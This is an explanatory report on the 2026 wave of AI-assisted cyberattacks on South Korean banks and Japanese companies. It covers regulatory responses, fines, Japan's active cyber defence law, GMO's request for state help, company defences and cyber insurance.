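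On 6 October the authorities issued a "caution"-level consumer alert and began a month of special measures against fraud. Jun (2026), in *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*, reports that financial companies had to open support lines for affected customers, report suspected fraud immediately and watch more closely for unusual payments. They were to share information about suspected fraud through a platform that also connects telephone companies and investigators, so that banks could stop payments to or from suspect accounts.

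The alert told customers not to trust callers merely because the callers knew their income or borrowing limit. Shinhan had lost that information, and a criminal posing as a loan adviser could use it to sound convincing. The alert also told customers to use the company's official website or main phone number to check whether their data had leaked.

Insurers and a securities firm told Jun at the time that they had found no leaks. By 29 October the attacks had spread to both industries, according to ETNEWS's *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026). The early statements may have been honest, but a company can miss a leak in a few days of searching.

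Parliament summoned the heads of the five largest commercial banks on 19 October, the first time since 2022 that all five had testified at the same audit. The chiefs of KB Kookmin and Shinhan apologised. *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports that Hana's chief promised to compensate customers in full for any losses, though the bank had confirmed none.

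### The criminal investigation

The police are investigating suspected violations of the law on information and communications networks, according to The Korea Times' *Police launch probe into recent cyber attacks at financial firms* (2026). The case may go to a new agency that handles cybercrime against key state facilities and hacks into electronic financial infrastructure.

The attackers remain unidentified in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024, according to a lawmaker's figures reported in The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). The police have unusually good leads this time because CrowdStrike recovered the attacker's own files. But identifying a suspect would not be enough for a trial if the suspect lives in a country that will not extradite them.

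### Reporting duties, fines and compensation

The law that applies to a breach depends on the data the bank lost. The Personal Information Protection Act covers personal data in general, but the Credit Information Act takes precedence for personal credit information, such as loan details. According to Do, KB Kookmin therefore notified South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (separate from the Japanese regulator of the same name), while Shinhan reported to the FSS. The commission said it would investigate Shinhan only if the FSS found matters the credit law did not cover.

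Since 2023, rules under the privacy law have generally given a company 72 hours after learning of a leak to tell the people affected. The same limit applies to notifying the authorities if the leak involves at least 1,000 people, sensitive data or identity numbers, or an outside intrusion. The credit law requires notice "without delay" instead of setting a number of hours.

KB noticed a possible leak on the night of 30 September and had notified the commission by 2 October, within the 72-hour deadline. But its first count of victims was far too low, and it did not correct the figure until 26 October. The corrected notice also listed credit information, so the credit law may cover part of KB's case as well.

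An amended privacy law took effect on 11 September, less than three weeks before Shinhan discovered its breach. It makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for protecting personal data. The maximum fine is ordinarily 3 percent of a company's total revenue, but the amended law raises it to 10 percent in certain cases, including repeated leaks and leaks caused intentionally or by gross negligence. The credit law was much milder when Lotte Card was breached in 2025, capping fines for leaks caused by weak security at 5 billion won.

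For a percentage fine, the calculation of the maximum is simple:

maximum fine = percentage set by law × revenue that counts

KakaoBank, an internet-only bank, reported operating revenue of about 2.95 trillion won for 2024. If all of that revenue counted toward the calculation, a 3 percent fine could reach 88.5 billion won. KakaoBank is only an example here and is not one of the four banks known to have lost data. The table compares this amount with the other ceilings.

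| Rule applied to the illustration | Calculation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Credit law as of 2025, leak caused by weak security | Fixed amount | 5 billion won |
| 3 percent, if only a tenth of revenue counts | 3% × 295 billion won | 8.9 billion won |
| 3 percent of all revenue | 3% × 2.95 trillion won | 88.5 billion won |
| 10 percent under the amended privacy law | 10% × 2.95 trillion won | 295 billion won |

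These are maximum fines, and a regulator would normally set a lower one after weighing the seriousness of the breach. The maximum for the same break-in could be 5 billion won or 295 billion won, depending on whether the bank lost credit information or other personal data and on how careless it was. It is unclear whether regulators have fined any of the banks over the autumn's breaches.

Customers' rights also depend on whether they lost money or data. If an intruder breaks into a financial company's systems and steals a customer's money, the law on electronic finance generally makes the company pay even if it was not at fault. If data is leaked, the privacy law lets the company avoid paying if it can prove that it did not act intentionally or negligently. Otherwise, a customer can claim up to 3 million won without proving the size of the loss, and courts can award up to five times the damage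 for intentional or grossly negligent leaks.

If all 25,000 affected Shinhan customers received the full 3 million won, the bank would owe 75 billion won, but that is very unlikely. After the leaks at three card companies in 2014, courts typically awarded around 100,000 won a person, which would total 2.5 billion won here. Hana's promise to cover "any losses" may do little for customers who lost no money but whose privacy was breached.

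### Changes proposed since the breaches

The proposal that has attracted the most attention predates the breaches and would amend the Electronic Financial Transactions Act, the main law on electronic finance, to allow fines of up to 3 percent of revenue after hacks and other security incidents. In June, South Korea's foreign investment ombudsman had already warned that such fines could weigh more heavily on foreign financial companies with large revenues (Park Doo-ho, 2026, *금융권 개인정보 유출, 매출 3% 과징금” 법안에 글로벌도 우려*).

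In November 2025, a member of the ruling Democratic Party had introduced another amendment to the same law, to make financial companies invest more in security. It went to a subcommittee in March, but the subcommittee had still not discussed it by 6 October. According to critics cited in *해킹 예상됐는데… 보안강화법 10개월째 국회 표류* (Gu, 2026), politicians and regulators had seen the danger coming and made the damage worse by failing to prepare.

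After the breaches, the FSS backed the 3 percent fine. Its governor, Lee Chan-jin, said on 3 November that the fine should apply "without exception" to companies hacked because they had neglected basic controls or known weaknesses. But on 24 November the subcommittee failed to agree on how to calculate the fine and when to exempt a company, and postponed the bill until December (Jeon, 2026, *국회 정무위, 해킹 금융사 '매출 3% 과징금' 법안 결론 못 내…내달 재논의*).

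Edaily's *금융사 해킹 과징금 3% 전금법…전체 매출 vs 관련 매출* (2026) describes the main disagreement over the bill: which revenue to use in calculating fines. This was still unsettled at the start of December. The Democratic Party wants to use a company's total revenue, while the opposition People Power Party objects to excessive fines. The alternative is to use only related revenue. If a breached broker service brought in a tenth of a bank's revenue, the alternative would cut the maximum fine by 90 percent.

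The FSC can change its own supervision rules without waiting for parliament. On 18 November it published a draft that would require every company under the electronic finance law to find and list all its IT assets. Companies with at least 2 trillion won in assets and 300 regular employees would have to check for weaknesses twice a year instead of once. *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에* (Ryu, 2026) reports that the consultation ran until 30 November and that the FSC wants the rules to take effect in the first quarter of 2027.

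On 24 November, the authorities made public a separate bill for cryptocurrency businesses. Yonhap's *디지털자산업자, 해킹 피해 과실 없어도 배상…금융사 수준 규제* (2026) reports that the bill would make digital-asset companies compensate customers for hacking losses even when the company was not at fault, and allow fines of up to 10 percent of revenue for incidents caused by breaking security rules. The bill would bring the rules for these companies closer to those for other financial companies, and it addresses the thefts of money in the autumn's attacks.

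### Core systems and supporting systems

Critics say the old approach left supporting systems exposed. The FSC's draft supports this view, because it would require companies to list all their IT assets, which suggests that existing rules did not. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike blamed incomplete testing, and Kim Seung-joo, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Sim and Teo that AI makes it easier to find systems that companies have long overlooked.

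The intruders at Shinhan, KB and Hana did not get into the systems that move customers' money, and the authorities found no leaked account passwords. The banks can fairly argue that the rules for these core systems, which are the strictest, worked. Attackers choose the easiest way in, so damage to other systems is partly a sign that the core systems were well defended. But this does not justify putting customer data on systems with weaker protection.

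Besides the gaps in the rules, many of the 130 deficient companies had failed to meet basic requirements, such as installing security updates and checking who may see a record. The FSS says it had also warned the industry about attacks by AI agents before the breaches, and that companies did too little in response. Gu reports, however, that the official guidance on AI threats was of no use in practice. If both accounts are right, the regulators had identified the danger but gave companies little help in dealing with it.

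The proposed asset list is probably more useful than the extra check. If flaws are equally likely to appear at any time of year, checking twice a year instead of once would cut the average time to find one from six months to three, but attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. The second check also would apply only to large companies, although Park found that deficiencies were relatively common among electronic payment firms and online lending platforms, many of which are small.

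The FSC is also reconsidering the rule that financial companies must keep their internal networks separate from outside ones. It planned to start a task force in November on abolishing the rule entirely and using AI to defend against AI attacks (Kim, 2026, *AI 공격은 AI로 방어"…금융위, 망분리 규제 전면해제 TF 이달 가동*). Separation does little to protect a broker page that has to be open to the internet, and it can make outside AI services harder to use. But it may be one reason the intruders got no further than the supporting systems. Abolishing the rule before companies have a complete list of those systems would be risky.

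### Whether heavier fines help

Regulators argue that heavier fines are needed because warnings have failed. A bank that can be fined at most 5 billion won may find it cheaper to accept the risk than to rebuild dozens of old systems, but a possible fine of 88.5 billion won could change that. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reports that the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, also wants to hold executives accountable for serious failures, which would give them a personal reason to approve the spending.

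This works only if companies expect to pay. Lee Jong-min (2026), in *금융사 금전제재 올 70% 깎여 … 흔들리는 징계 일관성*, found that when the authorities reduced a financial company's penalty this year, they cut it by more than 70 percent. They had become cautious after losing a series of court cases. A similar cut would reduce the 88.5 billion won in the illustration to less than 27 billion.

The opposing argument is that a company facing a huge fine may keep quiet, or avoid looking closely at its logs. Suppose a company that reports a breach will pay a fine *F*. If it hides the breach, the authorities find out with probability *q* and then add a further penalty *P*. Hiding is cheaper on average when

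*q* × (*F* + *P*) < *F*

If *F* and *P* are both 5 billion won, hiding a breach costs a company less on average than reporting it when the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. If *F* rises to 88.5 billion won and *P* stays the same, that threshold rises to about 95 percent. Halving the fine for companies that report promptly would lower it to about 47 percent. These penalties for concealment are invented, and the formula leaves out reputation and the threat to executives. It still shows why a heavier fine for the breach needs a heavier penalty for hiding it or a discount for reporting it.

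The autumn's events do not settle the question. Financial companies reported 40 incidents in the five weeks from 30 September, despite the tougher privacy law, so the threat of large fines did not stop all disclosure. The number of incidents that companies did not report is unknown. Companies also had good reason to expect that hidden breaches would be discovered, because the authorities were using the attackers' internet addresses to search for victims at the time. The breaches also do not show that the new fines fail to deter, because three weeks is too short to repair years of neglect.

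## Japan's response

South Korea could work largely through its financial regulators, but the Japanese victims came from so many industries that no single ministry oversaw them all. Most of the Japanese government's earlier cyber measures concerned critical infrastructure, such as power, telecommunications and finance. On 18 May 2026, ministries adopted a package for infrastructure operators in 15 sectors after discussing the risks from advanced AI, especially Anthropic's model Claude Mythos (Jiji Press, *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). On 31 July, the government adopted a policy to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect attacks early (Jiji Press, *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection*, 2026). A law on active cyber defence took effect on 1 October, just as the wave of breaches peaked. None of these measures focused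 mainly on retailers, restaurants and booking sites, which lost much of the data.

### Warnings, meetings and money

JPCERT/CC began looking for attack servers in early October, and the privacy commission and several ministries issued warnings between 7 and 9 October. On 9 October Masaaki Taira, who heads the cybersecurity headquarters of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), called the situation a "national cyberspace emergency". Sim and Teo report that a week later, after the intrusion at the alert provider Arcadia, the internal affairs minister told local governments to have more than one way of sending disaster information.

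It is unclear what the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator, ordered banks and brokers to do that autumn. The government had already chosen finance, ahead of other industries, for early measures against AI-driven attacks. The health ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a briefing on what appears to be the May package, lists those measures and a plan to extend them to other sectors.

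By 23 October the LDP was calling for an emergency taskforce to strengthen AI defences (Martins 2026, *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan*). Three days later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi held an emergency meeting of ministers and promised a package of measures by the following week (Japan Today, *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*). On 5 November the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates government cybersecurity work, published a notice urging organisations to take basic precautions with their websites and mobile apps.

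The government approved the package on 6 November. It was worth 10 billion yen, or about $63 million, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The table adds details from Jiji Press' *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (2026) and *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (2026).

| Measure | What it does | Timing |
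|---|---|---|
| Outreach Team | Officials contact companies that attackers have hit or may hit next, and urge them to check their defences | Began work on 27 November |
| Economy ministry's expert team | Uses AI to counter hackers and find weaknesses | Due by the end of November |
| Cyber rescue squad | Public and private experts help a victim with its first response | Secretariat due by the end of March 2027 |
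| Joint response team | Officials from the National Cybersecurity Office, the police, the defence ministry and other bodies go to organisations facing serious attacks | When needed |
| Active cyber defence | The government improves its ability to get into attackers' servers | Legal power in force since 1 October |

The sum is small for a national programme, only a quarter more than the roughly 8 billion yen that attackers reportedly demanded from GMO Internet Group alone. The Outreach Team has dozens of officials, too few to help every company that reported a breach in October, so it will have to choose among them.

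Even so, the Outreach Team may be the most useful measure against attacks like those GMO Ierae found. The team receives intelligence from companies and friendly governments, and it could use a list of targets recovered from an attack server to warn a company that has noticed nothing. But criminals already impersonate the National Cybersecurity Office, whose home page warns of suspicious emails in its name and of callers demanding money. A company that gets an unexpected call from the team will need a way to check that it is genuine.

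It is unclear whether the economy ministry's team was ready by its deadline. By early December the government had approved a budget and several teams, and had promised to make better use of its existing powers. Politicians had also proposed changes to the law. Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said on 27 October that the system might already be out of date and called for an "Active Cyber Defence 2.0", according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026). Members of the ruling camp wanted the state to be able to examine communications within Japan, which the law excludes, but this was still only a proposal in mid-November.

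### What the active cyber defence law allows

Active cyber defence is Japan's term for state powers to detect attacks early and to enter and disable the computers that attackers are using. Ordinary defence means repairing weaknesses and blocking intruders at the victim's own systems. Parliament passed the necessary laws in May 2025. *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (National Cybersecurity Office, 2025) explains how the powers fit together.

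The law's reporting duties apply to infrastructure operators that the government has designated by name. On 1 July 2026, there were 258 of them in 15 sectors, according to *能動的サイバー防御法の全体像と上場会社の実務対応* by Watanabe (2026), a lawyer at the firm Miyake. They must register certain important computer equipment and report attacks on it, with a full report due within 30 days. An operator that ignores an order to comply faces a fine of up to 2 million yen (about $13,000). In return, the government can share confidential information about threats with operators that join a joint council.

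Several companies in the autumn's news are on the list, including Daiwa Securities, SoftBank and the parcel carriers Sagawa and Yamato. But the law requires them to report an attack only if it affects equipment whose failure could disrupt an essential service. An outside supplier's system for customer inquiries, like the one through which Daiwa's data leaked, would probably not qualify. Designation applies to individual legal entities, so SoftBank's does not automatically cover its subsidiary IDC Frontier. The 15 sectors do not include retail, restaurants or travel booking.

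Infrastructure operators and other users will be able to give the government data on their own traffic, and the government will analyse what arrives from abroad and share the results. The government may also collect traffic without consent if it enters or leaves Japan, or passes through it between two other countries. To do so, the government must have reason to suspect a link to an attack, and investigating in another way must be extremely difficult. An independent commission must approve this collection in advance.

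A computer then filters the data before any official sees it. It keeps only technical information that appears relevant to an attack, such as IP addresses, times and commands sent to machines, and deletes the rest immediately. An email's text, subject line and attachments are off limits. An official who leaks a database of communications data can go to prison for up to four years.

The law does not let the state examine communications between two points in Japan. An attacker abroad can therefore rent a server in Japan and attack a Japanese company from there. The state could examine the attacker's connection to the server but not the server's connection to the company. Extending the law to domestic traffic would close this gap, but most of that traffic has nothing to do with attacks, and Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications.

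The police have the main role in disabling servers used in attacks. Specially designated officers may act when they find an attack, or signs of one, that could seriously harm people's lives, health or property without urgent action. They can order the server's administrator to deal with it, or they can connect to the server themselves, stop or delete the attack programs, and change the settings to lock the attacker out. They do not need a court warrant.

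The same independent commission must approve the operation beforehand. If there is no time, the police may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission has a chair and four other members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. If the server may be abroad, only National Police Agency officers can act, and the agency must first consult the foreign minister. The government's explanation mentions no exception to this consultation for urgent cases.

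The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, may join the police only on the prime minister's order. The attack must come from abroad, be exceptionally organised and threaten important computers belonging to the government, local authorities, infrastructure operators or certain defence companies. The military must also have skills or information essential to the response. The military has a separate power to protect its own computers and those of US forces in Japan.

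| Power | Who must approve | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Receive attack reports from infrastructure operators | No approval needed | 1 October 2026 |
| Disable an attacker's server | The commission, and consultation with the foreign minister if the server may be abroad | 1 October 2026 |
| Examine communications data | The commission, when the user has not consented | By 23 November 2027 |

None of this gives a private company the right to hack back. Watanabe stresses that the power to disable servers belongs to the state.

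### GMO Internet Group asks for help

On 24 October, less than a month after the law took effect, GMO Internet Group asked the government to use it against the people who had broken into its desktop service for traders. *GMO asks Japan to use new cyber defence powers after hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company wanted state agencies to trace, block and disable the attackers' systems. The company said this would be the first use of the powers. It had also asked the police to open a criminal investigation.

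The law may have allowed the police to help GMO Internet Group, although many people assumed it could not because the company is not a designated infrastructure operator. Designation determines who must report attacks, and the military's power mainly protects important public and infrastructure systems. But the police power, as the National Cybersecurity Office describes it, depends on the danger of serious harm, including harm to property. The attackers were threatening to place more unauthorised trades through customers' accounts at over 70 financial firms, and the police could reasonably have regarded that threat as urgent and serious.

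The company still had no right to an operation. In *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, the software engineer Jxck (2026) compares its appeal to a crime victim asking the police to search a suspect's home or set up roadblocks. The police decide how to respond to a reported crime. Taira, interviewed by Kuramae and Ito (2026) in *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(中)】｢約80億円要求｣GMOへの攻撃…国にできることは､経営者の責任は*, similarly told companies to go to the police first and then share details of the attack with the National Cybersecurity Office.

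Taira also said that active cyber defence was basically for national security, so it mattered whether the GMO case was a crime or a security threat. He admitted the boundary was becoming less clear. In 2023 ransomware stopped container traffic at the port of Nagoya for about three days. An attack like that may begin as extortion, but it becomes a security matter if a government is behind it. Investigators had not publicly established whether a government was behind the GMO attack, but a North Korean group was one possibility.

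When GMO made its appeal, the police could legally disable servers they knew about, but the power to examine communications data was not yet in force. To find other servers, they had to rely on the victim, security firms, foreign governments and ordinary investigation.

It is unclear whether the police carried out an operation for GMO, and the public may never find out because, according to Jxck, the authorities do not announce such operations. The commission must report to parliament how many operations it was asked to approve and how many it approved. Those figures would show how often the police use the power, but not necessarily against whom.

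### Whether disabling servers would help

An attacker who loses a server can rent another, so the benefit depends on how long each side needs. If the authorities take *d* days to find and disable a server, and the attacker takes *r* days to replace it, the attacker is out of action for this share of the time:

*r* ÷ (*d* + *r*)

If the police take two weeks to shut down a server and the attacker takes one day to replace it, the attacks stop only about 7 percent of the time. If the police took one day, the attacks would stop half the time. An attacker with several servers would lose less time in either case.

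Disabling an attacker's equipment works better when it is hard to replace. In 2024 the United States remotely removed malicious software from a network of old internet routers that the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon had taken over. Such a network takes time to build. If each replacement took two weeks, even police who needed two weeks to disable it would keep the attacker offline half the time. But an attacker with a saved copy of ARTEX and its settings could probably resume work on a new rented server within hours.

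Even a short interruption may stop a theft that is under way or give a company time to repair a flaw. Getting into the server may be more useful than switching it off, because officers could find target lists, stolen records or the keys to other machines. However, an attacker who notices the intrusion may wipe everything else, so investigators will sometimes learn more by watching quietly while warning the targets.

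In GMO's case, disabling a server would not have recovered login details the attackers had already copied. The company had more immediate remedies, such as asking brokers to block access from the affected service and end all active sessions. The attackers' leak site went offline within four days of the appeal, after GMO worked with other companies. This does not show that the new powers were needed, although a secret police operation cannot be ruled out.

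The law also makes a quick response harder when the server is abroad, as it usually will be. In 2024, more than 99 percent of the attack-related traffic that police observed came from foreign addresses. Entering a computer in another country may violate that country's sovereignty. Japan plans to rely on the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse such an act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other country. That argument is much easier to make for an attack on a power grid than for one on a shop's loyalty points.

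### The charge that GMO was shifting blame

Many people on the social network X accused GMO of presenting its own management failure as a national problem. Okada reports that Kumagai, the group's head, said the response to the in-house specialists' warnings was slow because staff had weighed the repairs against keeping the service available and against other work. The attackers claimed that every rented desktop had the same administrator account. That would be a basic fault, but the claim is unconfirmed because GMO had not published details of the weakness.

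Kumagai replied that he was not passing the company's responsibility to the state or begging for rescue. He said he knew that GMO was not a designated operator and that the decision was the government's. He argued that officials should consider the effect on the public, not just formal categories, because the attackers were holding people's financial assets hostage.

He has a point about the customers, who did not cause the weakness. Police still pursue a burglar when the owner has left a door unlocked. His wider argument is weaker. He called the attack a symbol of an age in which AI finds a weak point and breaks in after a simple instruction, yet he had published no evidence that these attackers used AI. If they got in through a poor setting that GMO's own staff had reported, the case supports faster repairs at least as much as stronger state powers.

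On 2 November Kumagai went further and said he wanted to propose a "Cyber Aegis" system to the government. It would detect hostile foreign IP addresses and immediately ask telecommunications companies to block them, according to Sumahon!!'s *GMO熊谷CEO、高市政権への「日本版金盾」提言に意欲か。記者会見にて発言* (2026). The headline compares the idea to China's system of internet censorship. The system would put free communication at risk and do little against an attacker who switches between hundreds of addresses. Some of those addresses may belong to ordinary people whose devices or connections the attacker is using. Blocking foreign addresses also would not stop an attack routed through a server in Japan.

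### Work with South Korea and other countries

At the meeting on 26 October, Takaichi said Japan would join global efforts to identify the attackers. The clearest results so far come from JPCERT/CC's work with overseas security firms, which is cooperation between specialists more than governments. Under the emergency package, the Outreach Team uses intelligence from allied and like-minded countries, and the economy ministry's experts are to work with AI developers in friendly nations. The new law also lets the government share its analysis of attacks with foreign governments.

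No joint investigation by Japan and South Korea is publicly known, although Japan may be among the unnamed countries working with the South Korean police. The two sides could compare the South Korean police's list of addresses from the bank attacks with the hundreds of suspect servers known to Japanese investigators. Police forces often exchange such information without announcing it.

Japan is also not known to have protested to China over ARTEX. A protest would have a weak basis without evidence that the Chinese state was involved, and it would be too late to ask China to withdraw the tool. Asking for help tracing a particular server or account would be more useful, but Japan would first need evidence linking it to China.

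## Company defences, costs and insurance

Governments can warn a company or disable an attacker's server, but only the company or its supplier can repair the website the attacker got in through. Most of the repairs needed after the autumn attacks date from before AI agents.

### Remedies for the weaknesses

Some of the advice comes from official bodies and some from firms that earn money when companies follow it.

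| Weakness | Remedy | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| A site pastes visitors' text into database commands | Send the text separately from the command | Cyber Security Cloud, which sells website protection |
| A page returns a record without checking who asked | Check every request on the server | South Korea's FSC, as part of its inspections; Cyber Security Cloud |
| Nobody has listed or tested a supporting system | List every system and the data it holds, then test them all | The FSC; Macnica and CrowdStrike, which sell security products |
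| Old customer records stay online | Delete them | Privacy law in both countries |
| An attacker spreads requests over hundreds of addresses | Set limits and alerts that do not depend on the address | JPCERT/CC for limits on requests; Cyber Security Cloud |

A site can prevent SQL injection by sending visitors' text to the database separately from its commands, which works whatever wording an AI agent tries. A filter in front of the site is weaker because it has to recognise each new wording. Cyber Security Cloud's report calls safe handling of input the fundamental remedy and a filter an extra layer, advice that deserves more trust because the company sells such filters.

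This repair would not have protected Shinhan's broker page, where the reported flaw was in the identity check. Before returning each record, the server needed to check whether the user was allowed to see it. Busan Bank had a similar problem. According to Ryu (2026), in *탈탈 털린 은행권, 계정·접근관리 대수술*, a web page did not properly check whether visitors had logged in, which exposed the data of the bank's 11 outsourced developers.

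A company cannot test or update a system it has forgotten. The experts in the Macnica group advised companies to list their public sites, phone apps and connected partners, along with the personal data they hold. For example, JPCERT/CC's alert of 8 October named a flaw in Metabase, a program for analysing company data, among the weaknesses attackers were using, and a company has to know that it runs Metabase before it can install the update. Inoue reports that the experts also warned companies that had already paid for a security test to check whether the testers left out their administration pages.

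Deleting data limits the loss when other defences fail. South Korea's privacy law requires companies to destroy personal data they no longer need, and Japan's requires them to try to. KB Kookmin's mobile staff system exposed details of former employees, who presumably no longer needed the system. The bank may have had to keep some of those records, but not necessarily on a system accessible from outside the bank.

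Alerts should measure how much data is leaving the system as well as where requests come from. If brokers together normally look up 500 applications an hour, an alarm set at 1,500 would go off during a fast theft whether the requests came from one address or 300. Cyber Security Cloud also suggests looking for surges in error messages and for replies of unusual size, which may contain stolen data. However, a patient attacker can stay below any threshold, and a low threshold will produce false alarms on busy days.

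### What the banks are spending

The 2025 and 2026 security budgets in the table come from Lee Do-hun (2026), *올해 정보보호 예산 KB국민은행 가장 많아*. The plans for 2027 come from Lee Hyo-jin (2026), *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree*, and, for NH NongHyup, from Jun (2026), *Major banks plan bigger cybersecurity budgets for 2027*. Amounts are in billions of won.

| Bank | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 plan | Customers whose data leaked |
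|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | 45.3 | 40.6 | 115 | About 25,000 |
| Hana | Lower than 2026 | 63.6 | 100.1 | 89 |
| KB Kookmin | Lower than 2026 | 86.1 | Over 100, not final | 1,750 |
| NH NongHyup | Lower than 2026 | 80.1 | About 100, under consideration | None known |
| Woori | 78.7 | 61.6 | 76.3 | None known |

Budget size alone does not explain the data losses. Shinhan had the smallest budget and lost the most customers' data, but Woori had cut its budget by more than a fifth and lost no customer data. Even after the planned increase, Woori will have less than it had in 2025. Kim (2026) reports in *보안에 1200억 쏟은 KB·신한·하나···고객정보는 뚫렸다* that Hana, KB and Shinhan together spent about 124 billion won on security that year, but the attackers still got in through supporting systems.

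KB expects to spend only 52 billion won of its 86.1 billion won budget for 2026. If it used the same share of a 100 billion won budget, it would spend about 60 billion won, well below its 2026 budget. Lee Hyo-jin also found that only 17 of KB's 1,673 IT employees were dedicated security specialists. The bank's chief information security officer, who is supposed to object when a project is unsafe, holds five posts. Of the four banks that supplied figures, only Woori reported that its security chief had delayed or vetoed a decision in the past three years.

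Some of the new money will go to fixing weaknesses that the attacks exposed. Hana is installing a system that limits what each account can do and records its use, and Busan Bank is rebuilding its system for managing outsourced staff, according to Ryu. Woori plans to concentrate on detection. It will collect access records from across the bank in one place and block threats automatically.

### AI defences or basic repairs

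Banks are also buying AI. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that Woori uses Xint, an AI testing tool from the Korean firm Theori, and that KB's in-house hackers are checking how well defensive products work against AI-driven attacks. Hana is working on automated penetration tests. NongHyup plans a system to look for weaknesses in AI models, data and services, but not until the second half of 2027.

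An official at one large bank told Park that security staff "cannot manually keep up with attacks that use AI". This is true of some attacks. At 30 requests a minute, an attacker who got one customer's record with each request would need about 14 hours to take 25,000 records, which is long enough for an alert night shift to notice. At ten requests a second, the theft would take 42 minutes, and staff who had to read an alarm, find the responsible manager and get permission to close the page might be too late. The speed of the Shinhan theft is not public.

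Although his company sells AI-based security products, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Moon that the banks also had to fix basic weaknesses. Once a flaw in a web page is fixed, attackers can't exploit it by sending requests faster. Detection systems, however, always have to keep up with the attacker, and if they block users automatically, a mistake can lock out thousands of customers faster than any employee could.

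AI testing can find flaws sooner, especially in supporting systems that human testers rarely reach, but it does not repair them. Test attacks on South Korean banks found over 20 percent more weaknesses in 2025 than the year before, and another 952 by August 2026, according to Ye (2026), in *은행 '보안 구멍' 20% 늘었는데 정보보호 투자는 되레 줄어*. The rise may partly reflect better testing. If a bank finds 100 flaws a month and repairs 60, its backlog grows by 40 a month. A tool that doubled the findings would increase that growth to 140 a month if repairs stayed the same.

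Basic repairs should therefore come first, at least for companies like the 130 that failed the FSC's review. Automated detection makes more sense once a company knows what systems it has. One could reasonably object that no company ever finishes its repairs, and that waiting for a perfect list of its systems would leave it defenceless. An alarm on the pages that return the most customer data is a cheap interim measure and may not need AI.

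### Losses and compensation

The best-documented costs are at GMO Internet Group, whose breach has no confirmed link to ARTEX. *Japanese Companies Compensate Users as Cyberattacks Buffet Economy* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) reports that the company promised to cover customers' losses from the unauthorised access and to give every customer a goodwill payment of 5,000 yen ($32). Its shares fell almost 16 percent on 26 October, while the Tokyo market rose slightly. The fall cut the company's value by roughly $400 million, enough to cover goodwill payments to more than 12 million people. Investors were probably also worried about lost business and the attackers' demand for $50 million.

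South Korean bank chiefs promised parliament that they would compensate customers for harm from the leaks, Ryu reports in *5대 은행장, 잇단 해킹에 보안 강화 약속…AI 대응 확대* (2026). It is unclear whether any bank has paid. In mid-October Karen Wu, an analyst at the rating agency Fitch, saw no material financial losses yet but expected penalties, compensation and higher security spending across the industry, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. She also warned that criminals could use the stolen data to send fraudulent messages, which would hurt customers first.

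Park's article linked the breaches to a fall in deposits. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell by 20.1 trillion won, or 3 percent, at the five largest banks between 30 September and 11 October. This is weak evidence that customers withdrew money because of the breaches, since the period began at the end of a quarter, when companies' balances can be unusually high, and the total includes Woori and NongHyup, which lost no data. Separate figures for each bank would show whether the breached banks lost more deposits than the others.

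Some costs in the month of the ARTEX attacks had a separate cause. In late October, programmers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and attackers made millions of attempts to exploit them. Jun reports that some Korean banks suspended services while they dealt with the flaws.

### How a cyber-insurance policy responds

Cyber insurance typically covers damages a company owes after a data breach, the cost of recovery and profits lost while its systems are down, according to Claims Journal's *AI-fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (2026). A company that discovers an intrusion usually must notify its insurer quickly and may need the insurer's approval before it hires investigators or promises money to customers.

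The example below is an invented online shop with 200,000 customers. The shop pays the first 10 million yen of any claim, and its insurance does not cover the first 12 hours of lost business.

| Cost | Million yen | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators establish what the intruder did | 40 | 40 |
| Letters and a call centre, at 200 yen a customer | 40 | 40 |
| Compensation, at 500 yen a customer | 100 | 100 |
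| Five days of lost profit | 50 | 45 |
| A better website | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 260 | 225 |

After the deduction, the insurer would pay 215 million yen under a policy with a 500 million yen limit, but only 100 million yen under one with a 100 million yen limit. Notification and compensation costs grow with the number of customers. At the same rates, those two items alone would come to 7 billion yen for a restaurant chain with 10 million members. The insurer might also refuse to treat a goodwill payment as compensation if the company had no legal duty to make it.

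Whether a policy can cover a fine depends on the country as well as the contract. Hong (2026) writes in *외형 커진 사이버 보험 '착시효과'⋯보험사·기업, 보장 수요 '엇박자'* that South Korea's "package" cyber policies cover regulatory fines, liability and the cost of managing a company's reputation. Britain's financial regulator forbids the firms it supervises to insure against its fines, because a fine that someone else pays is a poor deterrent. It is unclear whether Korean insurers would cover the much larger fines that parliament is considering, or how Japanese policies treat fines.

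### Attacks backed by a state

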